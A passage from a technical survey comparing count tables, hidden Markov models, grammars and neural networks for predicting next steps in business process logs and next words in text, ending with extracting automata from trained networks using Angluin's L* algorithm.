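In *Comprehensible Predictive Models for Business Processes*, Breuker, Matzner and colleagues (2016) used an approach from grammar inference to predict how current runs of a process would continue. They fitted a probabilistic automaton with hidden states to a log of past runs and designed a way of drawing it. The automaton resembles an HMM, except that the next hidden state depends on the symbol just produced as well as on the current state. They fitted it with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating which states the training runs passed through and recalculating the probabilities from those estimates.

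The drawings scored well by the standards of process discovery. On 20 artificial processes, Breuker and colleagues report an average fitness of 0.998 and a score of 0.908 on a measure of precision. Seven established discovery algorithms had scored between 0.737 and 0.879 on that precision measure in an earlier benchmark. The probabilities were less dependable. On 39 artificial processes with 700 training runs each, the automaton selected using validation data had an infinite log loss on seven, because it had assigned zero probability to something that then happened. With 35 training runs, this happened on 14.

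Breuker and colleagues compared their automaton with two count tables, one based on n-grams and one that uses the whole prefix as its history. Later papers mostly left out such baselines.

Evermann, Rehse and Fettke (2016), in *Predicting Process Behaviour using Deep Learning*, introduced the LSTM to next-event prediction. They knew of five earlier methods, all built on explicit models such as automata or HMMs. Only Breuker's team had made its software and data public, and the others supplied neither when asked, so the paper compares the LSTM only with that team's automaton. On held-out runs, the LSTM was 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate on three logs and 6 points less accurate on the other two. Evermann and colleagues argue that it is fairer to use the LSTM's accuracy on its training data, because Breuker's team had not cross-validated. By that measure, the LSTM was more accurate on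 four of the five logs. The abstract says the results surpass the state of the art.

The same paper gives a reason to doubt that a network was needed. Its authors measured mutual information, which is how much one symbol reveals about another some distance away. In English text it falls slowly with distance, following a power law, which Markov models cannot reproduce. In the event logs it fell exponentially, roughly as e^(−d/5) for a distance of d steps, and Markov models can reproduce that. An LSTM was therefore "not strictly necessary", in their words. Cutting the network's memory from 20 steps to 5 supported this: on the full BPI 2012 log of loan applications, accuracy went from 78.8% to 78.7%. (BPI stands for Business Process Intelligence, the name of an annual challenge that publishes real logs.)

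Researchers still went on to build more elaborate networks. In *Predictive Business Process Monitoring with LSTM Neural Networks* (2016), Tax, Verenich and colleagues gave an LSTM three extra inputs for each event: the time since the previous event, the time of day and the time of the week. They report that it was more accurate than both the automaton and the first LSTM. Later work used transformers and then language models, which either took logs converted to text or were given new input and output layers for the log's own symbols. Weytjens and Weber found that none of the papers they cite on next-step prediction included a baseline as simple as a table of each step's most frequent successor.

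Even the networks were difficult to compare with one another because, as Ketykó, Mannhardt and colleagues (2021) complain in *What Averages Do Not Tell*, papers prepared and evaluated their data differently. *Predictive Process Monitoring*, a survey by Fioretto and Masciari (2025), still describes deep learning as more accurate but harder to explain than simpler machine learning. Yet it also mentions a benchmark of 20 classifiers for next-event prediction in which a type of decision tree came first.

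### N-grams against LSTMs and transformers

In April 2026, Bollig and colleagues published a comparison in which every model received only the sequence of activities. They trained on 70% of each log, used 15% for validation and tested on the remaining 15%. The LSTM had two layers of 128 units, and the transformer had one layer and one attention head. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. Models marked "last 4" received only the four most recent symbols, the same history that a 5-gram uses.

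| Model | Sepsis | BPI 2012 | BPI 2013 | BPI 2017 | BPI 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gram | 62.46 | 84.83 | 72.61 | 86.99 | 71.90 |
| Soft voting | 65.68 | 85.31 | 72.54 | 87.16 | 74.57 |
| Adaptive voting | 62.55 | 85.58 | 72.66 | 86.90 | 72.71 |
| Promotion algorithm | 61.60 | 85.50 | 72.40 | 87.39 | 75.80 |
| LSTM | 64.91 | 85.87 | 73.89 | 88.42 | 82.07 |
| Transformer | 62.86 | 85.78 | 73.69 | 88.40 | 79.91 |
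| LSTM, last 4 | 51.50 | 73.35 | 63.27 | 81.38 | 69.51 |
| Transformer, last 4 | 57.24 | 73.47 | 56.87 | 81.07 | 68.68 |

The 5-gram trails the full LSTM by 1.0 to 2.5 points on four logs and by 10.2 points on BPI 2018. That log has the longest sequences, averaging 57 events, and the LSTM can use all of them. Training the 5-gram took 6 microseconds per event, compared with 556 for the LSTM, and each prediction took 57 microseconds, compared with 123.

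The three methods between the 5-gram and the LSTM in the table combine several n-grams to avoid choosing a single history length. Soft voting averages the probabilities from a 3-gram, a 4-gram, a 5-gram and a 6-gram. If these give the symbol d probabilities of 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and c the remainder, the averages are 0.675 for d and 0.325 for c, so the ensemble predicts d. AKOM would use only the longest history and give d probability 1, even if that history had occurred just once in training. Adaptive voting tracks the accuracy of each n-gram and uses the most accurate one so far for the next prediction.

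The promotion algorithm runs only two n-grams at a time. At first, a 3-gram makes the predictions while a 5-gram runs alongside it. After the 5-gram has led in running accuracy for 20 predictions, it takes over, and a 7-gram starts running alongside it. This can continue up to a 33-gram. The algorithm never returns to a shorter history, though Bollig and colleagues list that as future work.

According to the abstract, the ensembles "match or exceed the accuracy of non-windowed neural models" on real data. In the table, an ensemble exceeds the full LSTM only on the sepsis log, where soft voting leads by 0.77 points. The best ensemble is 0.3 points behind on BPI 2012, about 1 point behind on BPI 2013 and BPI 2017, and 6.3 points behind on BPI 2018. The BPI 2012 result could be called a match, and perhaps the BPI 2013 and BPI 2017 results, but not the BPI 2018 result. The wording in the body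 of the paper is more careful, and states that LSTMs achieve the highest accuracy on the real logs.

The win on the sepsis log is uncertain too. The lead is about 19 predictions out of roughly 2,400 in the test set, and the table has no error margins. Bollig and colleagues chose the n-grams for each ensemble by hand, keeping the combinations that did best in preliminary experiments. However, count tables also led on this log in the 2018 comparison.

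The networks might have scored higher with better training. An LSTM restricted to the last four symbols has the same information as a 5-gram, yet it scored 2.4 to 11.5 points lower, so the training must be at fault. In a separate test on artificial sequences that repeat AAABBB, the full LSTM was right 50% of the time, the same as always answering A. It had at most 70 training sequences, in batches of eight, and made no more than 20 passes through them, so training could adjust the weights only about 180 times. The sepsis log has 735 training sequences, which is still few enough that the same problem may have lowered the LSTM's accuracy.

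### Whether an ensemble of n-grams is still interpretable

Soft voting over n-grams is easier to follow than the average of 50 automata in the SPiCe competition. All four tables depend only on the last five symbols, so one could merge them into a single table that stores the averaged probabilities for each history of up to five symbols. The merged table is still a deterministic probabilistic automaton, as traceable as AKOM and just as hard to understand as a whole.

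The promotion algorithm is simpler still, because each prediction comes from one row of one table. But the active table depends on how earlier predictions turned out, including those for other cases, so two customers with identical histories can get different predictions on different days. An auditor would need to know when each promotion happened, though with eight n-grams there can be at most seven promotions. Adaptive voting is harder to audit because the active table can change after any event.

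On three of the five logs, the best ensemble beats the 5-gram by less than a point. The gains are larger on the sepsis log, where soft voting adds 3.2 points, and on BPI 2018, where the promotion algorithm adds 3.9. The promotion algorithm achieves this only by switching to longer histories, which require a table with far more rows.

### A successor table against four billion parameters

In June 2026, Weytjens and Weber compared an even simpler model with much larger networks. Their baseline predicts whichever activity most often followed the current one in the training data, which makes it a first-order Markov chain that outputs only the most probable next activity. They compared it with LSTMs of 40,000 to 1.1 million parameters, transformers of 100,000 to 85 million parameters that they trained from scratch, and pretrained versions of GPT-2 (2019) with up to 774 million parameters and Qwen-3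 (2025) with up to 4 billion.

The language models were adapted by replacing their input and output layers with new ones for the log's activities. These layers were trained along with the first and last blocks of the network, while most of the rest stayed frozen. Besides the activities, the networks received the employee or other resource responsible for each event and the time since the case began. For BPI12 and BPI17, two logs of loan applications, the input also included an amount of money. The baseline received only the last activity.

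Averaged over all sizes, the fine-tuned language models were more accurate than the successor table on only two of the seven logs, BPI12 and BPI17. Small transformers trained from scratch often did best. Larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones, nor was Qwen-3 consistently better than GPT-2. Weytjens and Weber found no consistent difference between the same architectures trained with and without pretraining.

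| Model | Running time |
|---|---|
| Successor table | 1–2 seconds |
| LSTM | 0.5–11 minutes |
| Transformer trained from scratch | 0.6–15 minutes |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 2–56 minutes |
| Qwen-3, fine-tuned | 4–281 minutes |

The evidence for the large networks is narrower than two wins in seven logs suggests, because both wins come from one company's loan applications. *Learning from the Data to Predict the Process* (Pfeiffer, Abb and colleagues, 2025) points out that BPI12 records an earlier version of the process in BPI17. These were also the only logs for which the networks received an amount, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of having that number from the benefit of a longer memory.

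A count table with a longer history might also have closed part of the gap. In the 2018 comparison, using two previous symbols instead of one removed about four fifths of the gap between the first-order chain and the best model on the BPI12 log. Bollig's 5-gram came within 1.5 points of the LSTM on both BPI 2012 and BPI 2017. Weytjens and Weber tested no table with more than one symbol of history, so their results don't show whether those two logs required a network or just a table with a longer history.

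Weytjens and Weber also tested only one way of using a language model. They replaced the input layer, which turns "send rejection letter" into an arbitrary code and makes it hard for the model to use what it learned about rejection letters from English text. They suspect that this mismatch is why pretraining did not help. They did not test models that read activity names as words, or any model above 4 billion parameters.

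The language models had higher accuracy overall than the LSTMs, but the LSTMs usually had higher macro-F1, which gives rare and common activities equal weight. BPI12 was the clear exception. On BPI19, accuracy was high and macro-F1 very low because the models learned the dominant activities and predicted the rest poorly.

The successor table always predicts the most common successor of the current activity, so it never predicts a rare step that isn't the most common successor of any activity. If 5% of applications go to a fraud check after the first review, the table will miss every one of them and lose little accuracy. On BPI12 and BPI17, the networks gained more in macro-F1 than in accuracy. The table may therefore be a poor choice for someone who wants warning of unusual steps, even where its accuracy is competitive.

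### Why the gaps are small

Business processes repeat themselves. Weytjens and Weber count how many different prefixes each log contains and how often the commonest ones occur:

| Log | Activities | Prefixes | Different prefixes | Share of the ten commonest | Conditional entropy (bits) | Language models beat the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPI12 | 37 | 173,498 | 37,060 | 24% | 0.40 | yes |
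| BPI15 | 324 | 201,243 | 168,344 | 5% | 0.25 | no |
| BPI17 | 63 | 1,100,691 | 246,844 | 14% | 0.32 | yes |
| BPI19 | 41 | 914,988 | 40,058 | 59% | 0.75 | no |
| BPI20, travel costs | 30 | 15,730 | 940 | 45% | 0.47 | no |
| BPI20, travel permits | 52 | 83,620 | 13,134 | 28% | 0.58 | no |
| BPI20, payment requests | 18 | 30,153 | 245 | 78% | 0.49 | no |

In the log of payment requests, each prefix occurs 123 times on average, and ten prefixes make up more than three quarters of the data, so a large network can learn little that a short table does not already contain.

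Conditional entropy measures how uncertain the next activity remains once the prefix is known:

H = − Σ_w P(w) Σ_σ P(σ | w) log₂ P(σ | w)

The outer sum runs over the prefixes w, weighted by how often each occurs, and the inner sum runs over the symbols σ that could follow. If the probabilities are the true ones, no model that uses only the prefix, however large, can have an average log loss below H. Accuracy is limited too. If every prefix had two possible successors, with the same two probabilities each time, an entropy of 0.49 bits would mean that the more likely successor followed about 89% of the time, so no such model could be expected to predict more than about 89% of next steps correctly.

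This ceiling is reliable only if the probability estimates are. All the models did badly on BPI15, even though it has the lowest entropy in the table and should therefore be the easiest log to predict. At least 135,000 of its 201,000 prefixes must occur only once. Each of these has only one recorded successor, so it adds nothing to the estimated entropy, even if the process itself is hard to predict.

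A low entropy given the whole prefix does not guarantee that a short table will do well, either. In the small log used earlier, with a,b,c twice and b,a,c three times, the whole prefix leaves no doubt about what follows once a run has begun. Someone who knows only that the last symbol was b faces a choice between a and c with 0.97 bits of uncertainty. The most that a longer memory can save in log loss is the difference:

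H(next | last symbol) − H(next | whole prefix)

Weytjens and Weber report only the second term. Bollig's results suggest that the difference becomes small on most logs once the table covers four symbols instead of one, and Evermann's test with five steps suggests the same.

Repetition also affects how to interpret the test scores. Pfeiffer and colleagues found that in five public logs, about 80% or more of the test prefixes also appeared in the training data, and in two of the logs nearly all of them did. Splitting by date does not prevent this. When they trained on the older half of BPI12 and BPI17 and tested on the newer half, the overlap was still about 78%.

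They then calculated the highest accuracy possible for a predictor that knew the test answers but had to give the same prediction whenever a prefix recurred. On a help-desk log, where almost every test prefix had also appeared in the training data, this limit was below 80%. On many of the logs, a 3-gram table came almost as close to the limit as a neural network that also used event attributes. When the limit is low and most test prefixes are in the training data, models of very different quality can get similar scores.

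I would not call the overlap a flaw in every respect, since a company's future cases will mostly resemble its past ones.

A test with 80% familiar prefixes is realistic for routine use, but it provides little evidence of how a model handles cases unlike any it has seen.

Pfeiffer and colleagues removed every familiar prefix from the newer halves of the two loan logs. An LSTM's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 81.5% on BPI12 and from 87.2% to 81.2% on BPI17. The accuracy of the network that also used event attributes fell further, from 83.1% to 72.2% on BPI12 and from 91.2% to 82.7% on BPI17. They conclude that the networks generalise well, but they did not test the 3-gram in the same way. It might not have done badly, because it predicts from only the last two symbols, which can be familiar even when the whole prefix is new.

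Accuracy can also hide real differences. Pfeiffer and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to assign probabilities of 0.47 and 0.51 to two parallel steps, D and E, and so always predicts E. If E comes next in 500 of 950 cases, the model's accuracy is 53%. If the mix shifts to 250 of 700, its accuracy drops to 36%, although both steps remain possible and the log loss barely changes. Both 2026 studies scored only the top choice, so their results would not show whether a network gave better probabilities than a count table.

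### Extra inputs and parallel steps

Attributes such as times, amounts and employees are harder to add to a count table than to a network. When Evermann and colleagues combined each event type in BPI 2012 with the employee responsible, the number of symbols rose from 24 to 877, and a table would have to spread its counts over all of them. Adding the employee or department raised their LSTM's accuracy on held-out runs by 0.7 to 3.5 points on five versions of the logs and lowered it slightly on three. In the 2025 study, the network with attributes scored 4 points higher than the plain LSTM on BPI17 and 1.4 points lower on BPI12, though the two also differed in design.

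Parallel steps can make a short n-gram table fail even without attributes. Pfeiffer and colleagues simulated a process in which five steps, D to H, happen in any order before step I. They trained an LSTM on some of the 120 possible orders and tested it on others, and it always correctly predicted what came after the parallel block. A 5-gram could not do this reliably because it uses only the previous four steps. If those are E,F,G,H, the next step is I if D has already happened and D if it has not. A 6-gram can distinguish the two cases, but only for orders that occurred in training.

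The window-based automaton from the 2018 comparison is a readable model that can also solve this problem. Its states are sets of the last five symbols, so every order of D to H leads to the same state, from which it predicts I. Neither of the 2026 studies included it.

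## Natural language: count tables, hidden Markov models and grammars

A count table that covers the last four steps is nearly as accurate as an LSTM on most business logs, but not on English text. For many years, researchers usually tested language models on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper articles that linguists had annotated with sentence structure. Its standard version for language modelling has 929,000 training words and a vocabulary of 10,000, with a single placeholder for all rarer words. WikiText-2, which comes from Wikipedia, has 2 million training words and a vocabulary of 33,000.

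*Scaling Hidden Markov Language Models* (Chiu and Rush, 2020) reports perplexities (lower is better) for count tables, HMMs and neural networks on both datasets. The table adds one HMM from *Dynamic Programming in Rank Space* (Yang, Liu and Tu, 2022), which uses the same version of the Penn Treebank.

| Model | Parameters (Penn Treebank) | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMM, 900 states (2018) | 10 million | 284.6 (validation) | – |
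| Feedforward network, last 4 words (2020) | 2.9 million | 152.0 | 195.0 |
| 5-gram, Kneser-Ney smoothing (1990s method) | 2 million | 141.2 | 234.3 |
| Low-rank HMM, 32,768 states (2022) | – | 126.4 | – |
| HMM with word groups, 32,768 states (2020) | 11.4 million | 116.0 | 158.2 |
| Small LSTM (2020) | 3.6 million | 88.8 | 117.5 |
| AWD-LSTM (2017) | 24 million | 57.3 | 65.8 |

The 5-gram is a strong count-based model. It uses Kneser-Ney smoothing, which subtracts a fixed amount from every count and redistributes the freed probability using shorter histories. The estimates from shorter histories favour words that occur after many different words. "Francisco" may be common in a newspaper, but it is a poor guess after an unfamiliar word because it nearly always follows "San".

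Even so, the AWD-LSTM, a carefully regularised LSTM, has a log loss 1.3 bits per word lower than the 5-gram's. That gap is larger than the uncertainty about the next step, given the prefix, in any of the business logs that Weytjens and Weber studied.

The feedforward network and the 5-gram both use the previous four words, so comparing them shows what a network adds. The network did better on WikiText-2 and worse on the Penn Treebank. The small LSTM has only slightly more parameters than the feedforward network but can use all the earlier words, and its perplexity is about 40% lower on both datasets. Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from words further back. On the BPI 2012 log, by contrast, a longer memory barely helped.

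*Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) found that transformers did worse than counting when the data came from n-gram models with arbitrary probabilities. In real language, by contrast, words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts, so a network can apply what it has learned about one word to similar words.

All these scores predate the leading language models of 2026, which are transformers trained on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Those models can write software and solve mathematical problems, which no 5-gram, HMM or grammar can do. The benchmark is still useful because it is one of the few on which researchers tested all these kinds of model.

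### Hidden Markov models with 32,768 states

The main obstacle to using a large HMM is the amount of computation it requires. The forward algorithm processes every transition between states, so with 32,768 states it would process about 1.07 billion transitions for each word. Chiu and Rush divided the states into 128 groups of 256 and allowed each word to come from only one group. This leaves only 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible transitions between two known neighbouring words. They assigned words to groups using Brown clustering, a 1992 method that puts words with similar neighbours together.

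They also used a neural network to generate the HMM's probabilities, so that similar states and words could share what the model learned. In a test with half as many states, this reduced the number of parameters from 423 million to 7.2 million and the validation perplexity from 169 to 134. After training, one can store the probabilities and discard the network, which leaves an ordinary HMM.

Chiu, Deng and Rush (2022), in *Low-Rank Constraints for Fast Inference in Structured Models*, reduced the cost in another way, without word groups. In their HMM, a transition effectively passes through one of a smaller number N of intermediate categories r:

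P(next state | state) = Σᵣ P(r | state) × P(next state | r)

For L states, this takes about 2 × L × N steps per word instead of L². A model with 16,384 states and 2,048 categories had a test perplexity of 131.8, slightly better than the 136.8 of an unrestricted HMM with the same number of states. An HMM with word groups reached 119.5. For the low-rank HMM in the table above, Yang and colleagues doubled the number of states to 32,768 and used 4,096 categories. They point out that the roles of states and categories are roughly interchangeable, so their model is close to an HMM with 4,096 states.

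Scaling made HMMs better than 5-grams but did not bring them near the AWD-LSTM, whose perplexity is half that of the best HMM. The larger HMMs also lost most of the readability of small ones. In the 32,768-state model, each word narrows the state only to a group of 256, so a ten-word prefix has about 10²⁴ possible paths. A program can calculate each state's exact probability at any point, but knowing that state 20,417 has probability 0.8 helps only a reader who knows what that state represents.

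### How a grammar predicts the next word

A probabilistic grammar predicts a word by adding up the probabilities of all the sentences that could still follow. In the small example grammar below, NP stands for a noun phrase, PP for a phrase that begins with a preposition, N for a noun and VP for a verb phrase.

| Rule | Probability |
|---|---|
| S → NP VP | 1 |
| NP → the N | 3/4 |
| NP → NP PP | 1/4 |
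| PP → near NP | 1 |
| N → dog, N → cat | 1/2 each |
| VP → barks, VP → meows | 1/2 each |

Sentences that begin with "the dog" have a total probability of 1/2. The sentence "the dog barks" has probability 3/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/16, and no other sentence begins with these three words. The probability of "barks" after "the dog" is therefore 3/16 ÷ 1/2 = 3/8. The probability of "meows" is also 3/8, and the probability of "near" is the remaining 1/4.

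After "the dog near the cat", another "near" can belong to either of two trees. It may begin a description of the cat, which has probability 1/4, or a second description of the dog, which has probability 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16. The grammar gives "near" the sum of the two, 7/16, which covers both trees, so there is no need to choose between them.

Now suppose that in the real data dogs only bark and cats only meow. The grammar still produces the right tree for every sentence, but after "the dog" it gives "meows" the same probability as "barks". This adds one bit of log loss at every verb. The rule for a verb phrase does not depend on the noun, which is what "context-free" means. A table that uses one previous word would get "the dog barks" right, but it would predict "meows" after "the dog near the cat".

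A grammar can solve both cases by having separate categories for phrases about dogs and phrases about cats. But the number of possible rules grows with the cube of the number of categories, because each rule links a phrase to its two parts. With 30 categories for phrases and 60 for single words, there are 30 × 90 × 90 = 243,000 such rules. With 100 and 200, there are 9 million. Chiu and colleagues found that moving from the smaller grammar to the larger one lowered perplexity on the Penn Treebank from 252.6 to 191.1. Their low-rank grammar came close, at 194.3, and ran faster.

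Yang and colleagues used up to 4,500 phrase categories and 9,000 word categories, which allow about 820 billion rules of this kind. Their program never writes these rules out. It chooses one of 1,000 intermediate categories for each phrase, then uses that category to choose the left and right parts separately. The result is still a probabilistic grammar, but no one could read it as a list of rules.

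### Why better trees need not mean better predictions

Researchers usually judge grammars learned from plain text by comparing the phrases in their trees with those that linguists marked, and report an F1 score from 0 to 100. *Compound Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars for Grammar Induction* (2019) reports both this score and perplexity. Kim, Dyer and Rush removed punctuation and treated every sentence separately, so their perplexities are not comparable with those in the first table.

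Their basic grammar has 30 phrase categories and 60 word categories, and a neural network generates its rule probabilities. Their compound grammar also draws a list of 64 numbers for each sentence, and the rule probabilities depend on that list. In the example above, the list could record that a sentence is about dogs, which would make "barks" more likely without any new categories. Because the probabilities vary by sentence, a reader no longer has one fixed set to study.

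The best run of the compound grammar had a parsing F1 of 60.1, compared with 39.5 for a baseline that always branches to the right. Some of its categories matched those of linguists, such as prepositional phrases. Yet it predicted words less well than an LSTM, with a perplexity of 196.3 compared with 86.2. It also scored 50.7%, about chance, on a test in which a model has to give "the senators near the assistant are old" a higher probability than the same sentence with "is". The tree is the same in both versions, so a correct tree does not help unless the categories also record whether the subject is plural.

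Better word prediction can even make the trees worse. When Kim and colleagues let the grammar's word probabilities depend on an LSTM that had read the earlier words, the grammar's perplexity nearly matched that of a neural language model, but its F1 fell to about 25. The LSTM could predict the words without useful trees, so training did little to favor them. But both scores can improve together. When Yang and colleagues added categories to their grammar, perplexity tended to fall and F1 rose, reaching 64.1 for the largest grammar.

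*Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (Dyer, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2016) introduced models of the same name, which use trees without the context-free restriction. In a simplified version, the network at each step either produces the next word or joins the last two pieces into a phrase, and each choice can depend on everything before it. Dyer and colleagues trained the full model on trees annotated by linguists and found that it predicted words better than ordinary recurrent networks of the time.

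*Unsupervised Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (Kim, Rush and colleagues, 2019) describes training such a model without annotated trees. The experiments used a different version of the Penn Treebank, which includes punctuation and has a vocabulary of about 24,000. A Kneser-Ney 5-gram model has a perplexity of 169.3 on this version.

| Model | Perplexity | F1 of the trees |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network without trees | 93.2 | – |
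| With random trees | 113.2 | 17.0 |
| With trees that always branch right | 93.3 | 34.8 |
| With trees learned from text | 90.6 | 40.7 |
| With linguists' trees | 88.7 | 68.1 |

Training the network on linguists' trees raised F1 by 27 points compared with learning from text alone, but lowered perplexity by only 1.9. Random trees made its predictions clearly worse, so the network does use the trees, but it can predict well with rather poor ones.

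Training on good trees improved a model's grammar more than its perplexity. In their study of compound grammars, Kim and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network grammar on the compound grammar's trees. This model chose the grammatical sentence 70.0% of the time, compared with 60.9% for the LSTM, although its perplexity was slightly worse, at 89.8. After further training on text alone, it did better than the LSTM on both measures, choosing the grammatical sentence 76.1% of the time and reaching a perplexity of 83.7. A reader can inspect the trees of such a model, but a neural network with unlabelled states still computes its word probabilities.

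### N-grams of unlimited length

HMMs and grammars compress the training text into categories. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps the text and searches it for the longest match to the preceding words, like AKOM with no limit on the length of the history.

The program counts phrases as it needs them, because counts for every possible history would be impossible to store. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the text a,b,a,c, the order is a,b,a,c, then a,c, then b,a,c, then c. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other, so the program only has to find the first and the last to count them. In this example, two entries begin with a, and it is followed by b in one and c in the other. Indexing 1.4 trillion tokens takes 10 terabytes of disk space, and a prediction takes less than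 0.2 seconds.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on samples from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, using counts from its 360-billion-token training set. They called a prediction correct if the actual next token received more than half of the probability. A 5-gram model was correct 29% of the time and the unlimited model 47%. Accuracy was above 75% when the matching history was at least 15 tokens long. Pitkow and Pirolli had also found, for web visits, that longer matching histories gave more accurate predictions.

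Test text that also appears in the training data could inflate such a result, so Liu and colleagues removed training documents that overlapped heavily with the test documents. They acknowledge that it is hard to say which repetitions are unfair and which would also occur in real use. The model was good at finishing words, common phrases and names, but worse at recalling facts.

Because the model gives many tokens a probability of zero, its own perplexity would be infinite. Liu and colleagues instead mixed it with neural models:

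P = λ × P(counts) + (1 − λ) × P(neural)

They used validation data to choose two values of the weight λ, one for histories with a single observed continuation and one for the rest.

| Neural model | Perplexity alone | With counts from the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters (2019) | 22.86 | 13.58 |
| GPT-2, 1.6 billion | 14.61 | 9.93 |
| GPT-J, 6.7 billion | 6.51 | 5.85 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion (2023) | 5.83 | 5.06 |
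| Llama-2, 70 billion | 4.65 | 4.20 |

The GPT and Llama models split text into tokens differently, so perplexities are comparable only within each family. None of these figures is comparable with those for the Penn Treebank. The counts lowered perplexity for every model, including GPT-J, which had already been trained on the Pile, but they helped larger models less. Lower perplexity did not guarantee better writing. In preliminary tests, the counts sometimes introduced an irrelevant word, and the generated text then digressed.

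The unlimited model is unusually traceable, because a reader can look up the documents behind a prediction. In the mixture, this applies only to the share that comes from the counts. No one could understand the model as a whole. Liu and colleagues indexed a total of 5 trillion tokens, which contain at least 2 quadrillion different n-grams. Reading the text alone, at 300 tokens a minute without a break, would take about 32,000 years.

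Counts can still improve new transformers. In *The COUNT*, Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026) used a table of up to 797 gigabytes that lists the most frequent next tokens after each history of up to five tokens. They converted each list into a vector and added it to the transformer's input. A transformer without the table would have needed 46% to 89% more computing power in training to predict text equally well, and 6% to 56% more to perform equally well on benchmark tasks.

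People can edit this table after training. Mixing in counts from mathematical, medical or legal text raised the probabilities the model gave to correct answers in that field, without retraining. But the table is only an input, so reading it does not explain the transformer's predictions. The largest transformer tested had 1 billion parameters, and the benefit for today's leading models is unknown.

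### N-gram rules that imitate a transformer

Counts might also describe what a transformer has learned. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on simple children's stories and tried to match its predictions with rules based on counts from the same stories. Each rule uses up to seven previous tokens and can keep a token, ignore it or replace it with a wildcard that matches any token. For example, the transformer and one of the rules both had "play" as their top prediction after "Roxy loved to". That rule matches a full stop, then any token, then "loved to".

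For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's. On new stories, the rule's top choice matched the transformer's in 78% of cases, or 79% with a different measure of closeness. For a larger transformer trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68%.

These figures are easy to overrate because Nguyen chose each rule from several hundred after seeing the transformer's answer. A rule fixed in advance is a fairer test of a surrogate. One such rule, which always uses the longest matching history of up to seven tokens, agreed with the transformer in only 56.7% of cases on the children's stories. Nguyen says that the rules describe the predictions without explaining them, since the method does not show in advance which rule will fit.

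The transformer's predictions also shift during training, first towards rules with short histories, then away from those and closer to rules with long ones. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites similar findings for other models. Simple statistics do not disappear entirely, though. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) found small sets of parameters inside trained transformers that are necessary and sufficient for predictions based on the current token alone.

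Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether larger models follow counts more closely. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compared the Pythia family of transformers with a 5-gram trained on Wikipedia. The correlation between the transformer's predictions and the 5-gram's fell from 0.57 for the model with 70 million parameters to 0.44 for the one with 2.8 billion. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, found that, in the same family, agreement with counts generally grew with size.

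The difference is that Izzo counted what followed each exact string of tokens in the models' own training data, using the whole context, however long. For 20% of the contexts tested, a model's probabilities matched these counts almost perfectly. Izzo deliberately included many contexts that recur in the training data, so the sample does not represent ordinary text. In a random sample, about 99% of contexts would have occurred only once. For many of the other contexts tested, the probabilities and counts differed greatly, and the models had particular trouble with frequent contexts that can continue in many ways.

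Together, the two results suggest that larger transformers reproduce long passages from their training data more exactly but depend less on the last few words. A short count table, the easiest kind for a person to check, therefore becomes a poorer surrogate as the transformer grows.

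## Extracting automata from trained networks

Short count tables imitate large transformers poorly, but a surrogate can also be an automaton. The proposal is to train a network for accuracy, build an automaton that gives the same answers, and read the automaton instead. The automaton must agree closely with the network and be small enough to read. Researchers have achieved both on simple artificial tasks, but much less often on real data.

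### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Much of this work uses L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns a deterministic automaton that accepts some strings and rejects others. It relies on a teacher to answer membership queries, about whether a particular string belongs to the language, and equivalence queries, about whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the proposed automaton is wrong, the teacher must supply a counterexample, which is a string that the automaton misclassifies.

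Suppose the teacher is a network that accepts strings of a's and b's with an even number of a's. L* keeps a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix. Each cell is 1 if the network accepts the prefix followed by the suffix, and 0 otherwise. At first the only suffix is the empty one. The network accepts the empty string, so the empty prefix gets a 1. L* then tries the one-letter extensions. The string b also gets a 1, so L* treats it as the same state as the empty prefix, while a gets a 0 and needs a new state. From there, aa gets a 1 and ab gets a 0, which both match existing rows. After five membership queries, every transition leads to a known state, and L* has a two-state automaton in which a switches between the states and b leaves the state unchanged.

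The first hypothesis is often wrong. If the network accepts strings in which the number of a's is a multiple of three, then a, aa and ab all get a 0, and L* treats them as one state. Its hypothesis rejects every string that contains an a. The string aaa, which the network accepts, is a counterexample. L* takes the suffix a from it and adds a column:

| Prefix | With nothing added | With a added |
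|---|---|---|
| empty | 1 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 |
| aa | 0 | 1 |

The rows for a and aa now differ, so aa becomes a third state and the next hypothesis is correct.

A network can answer membership queries easily, since one only has to run it on the string. Equivalence queries are the hard part, because there are infinitely many strings to compare. The simplest substitute is to test random samples. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, give the number of samples for the i-th equivalence query as

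n = (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i × ln 2)

With this many samples, there is at most a δ chance of ever accepting an automaton that disagrees with the network on more than a share ε of the sampled distribution. For ε = δ = 0.01, the first query needs 530 samples. The guarantee covers only the distribution the samples come from, so a bad automaton can pass if its mistakes are on strings that random sampling rarely produces.

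### Networks that accept or reject strings

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used the network's internal state to search for counterexamples in a better way. Their program divides the network's states into regions and treats each region as one state of a second, rougher automaton. It explores this automaton and L*'s hypothesis side by side. When the two classify a string differently, the program runs the network on it. If L*'s hypothesis was wrong, the string is a counterexample. Otherwise the regions were too coarse, and the program splits one. Every counterexample found this way is genuine, but the search can end with two automata that are equivalent to each other and not to the network.

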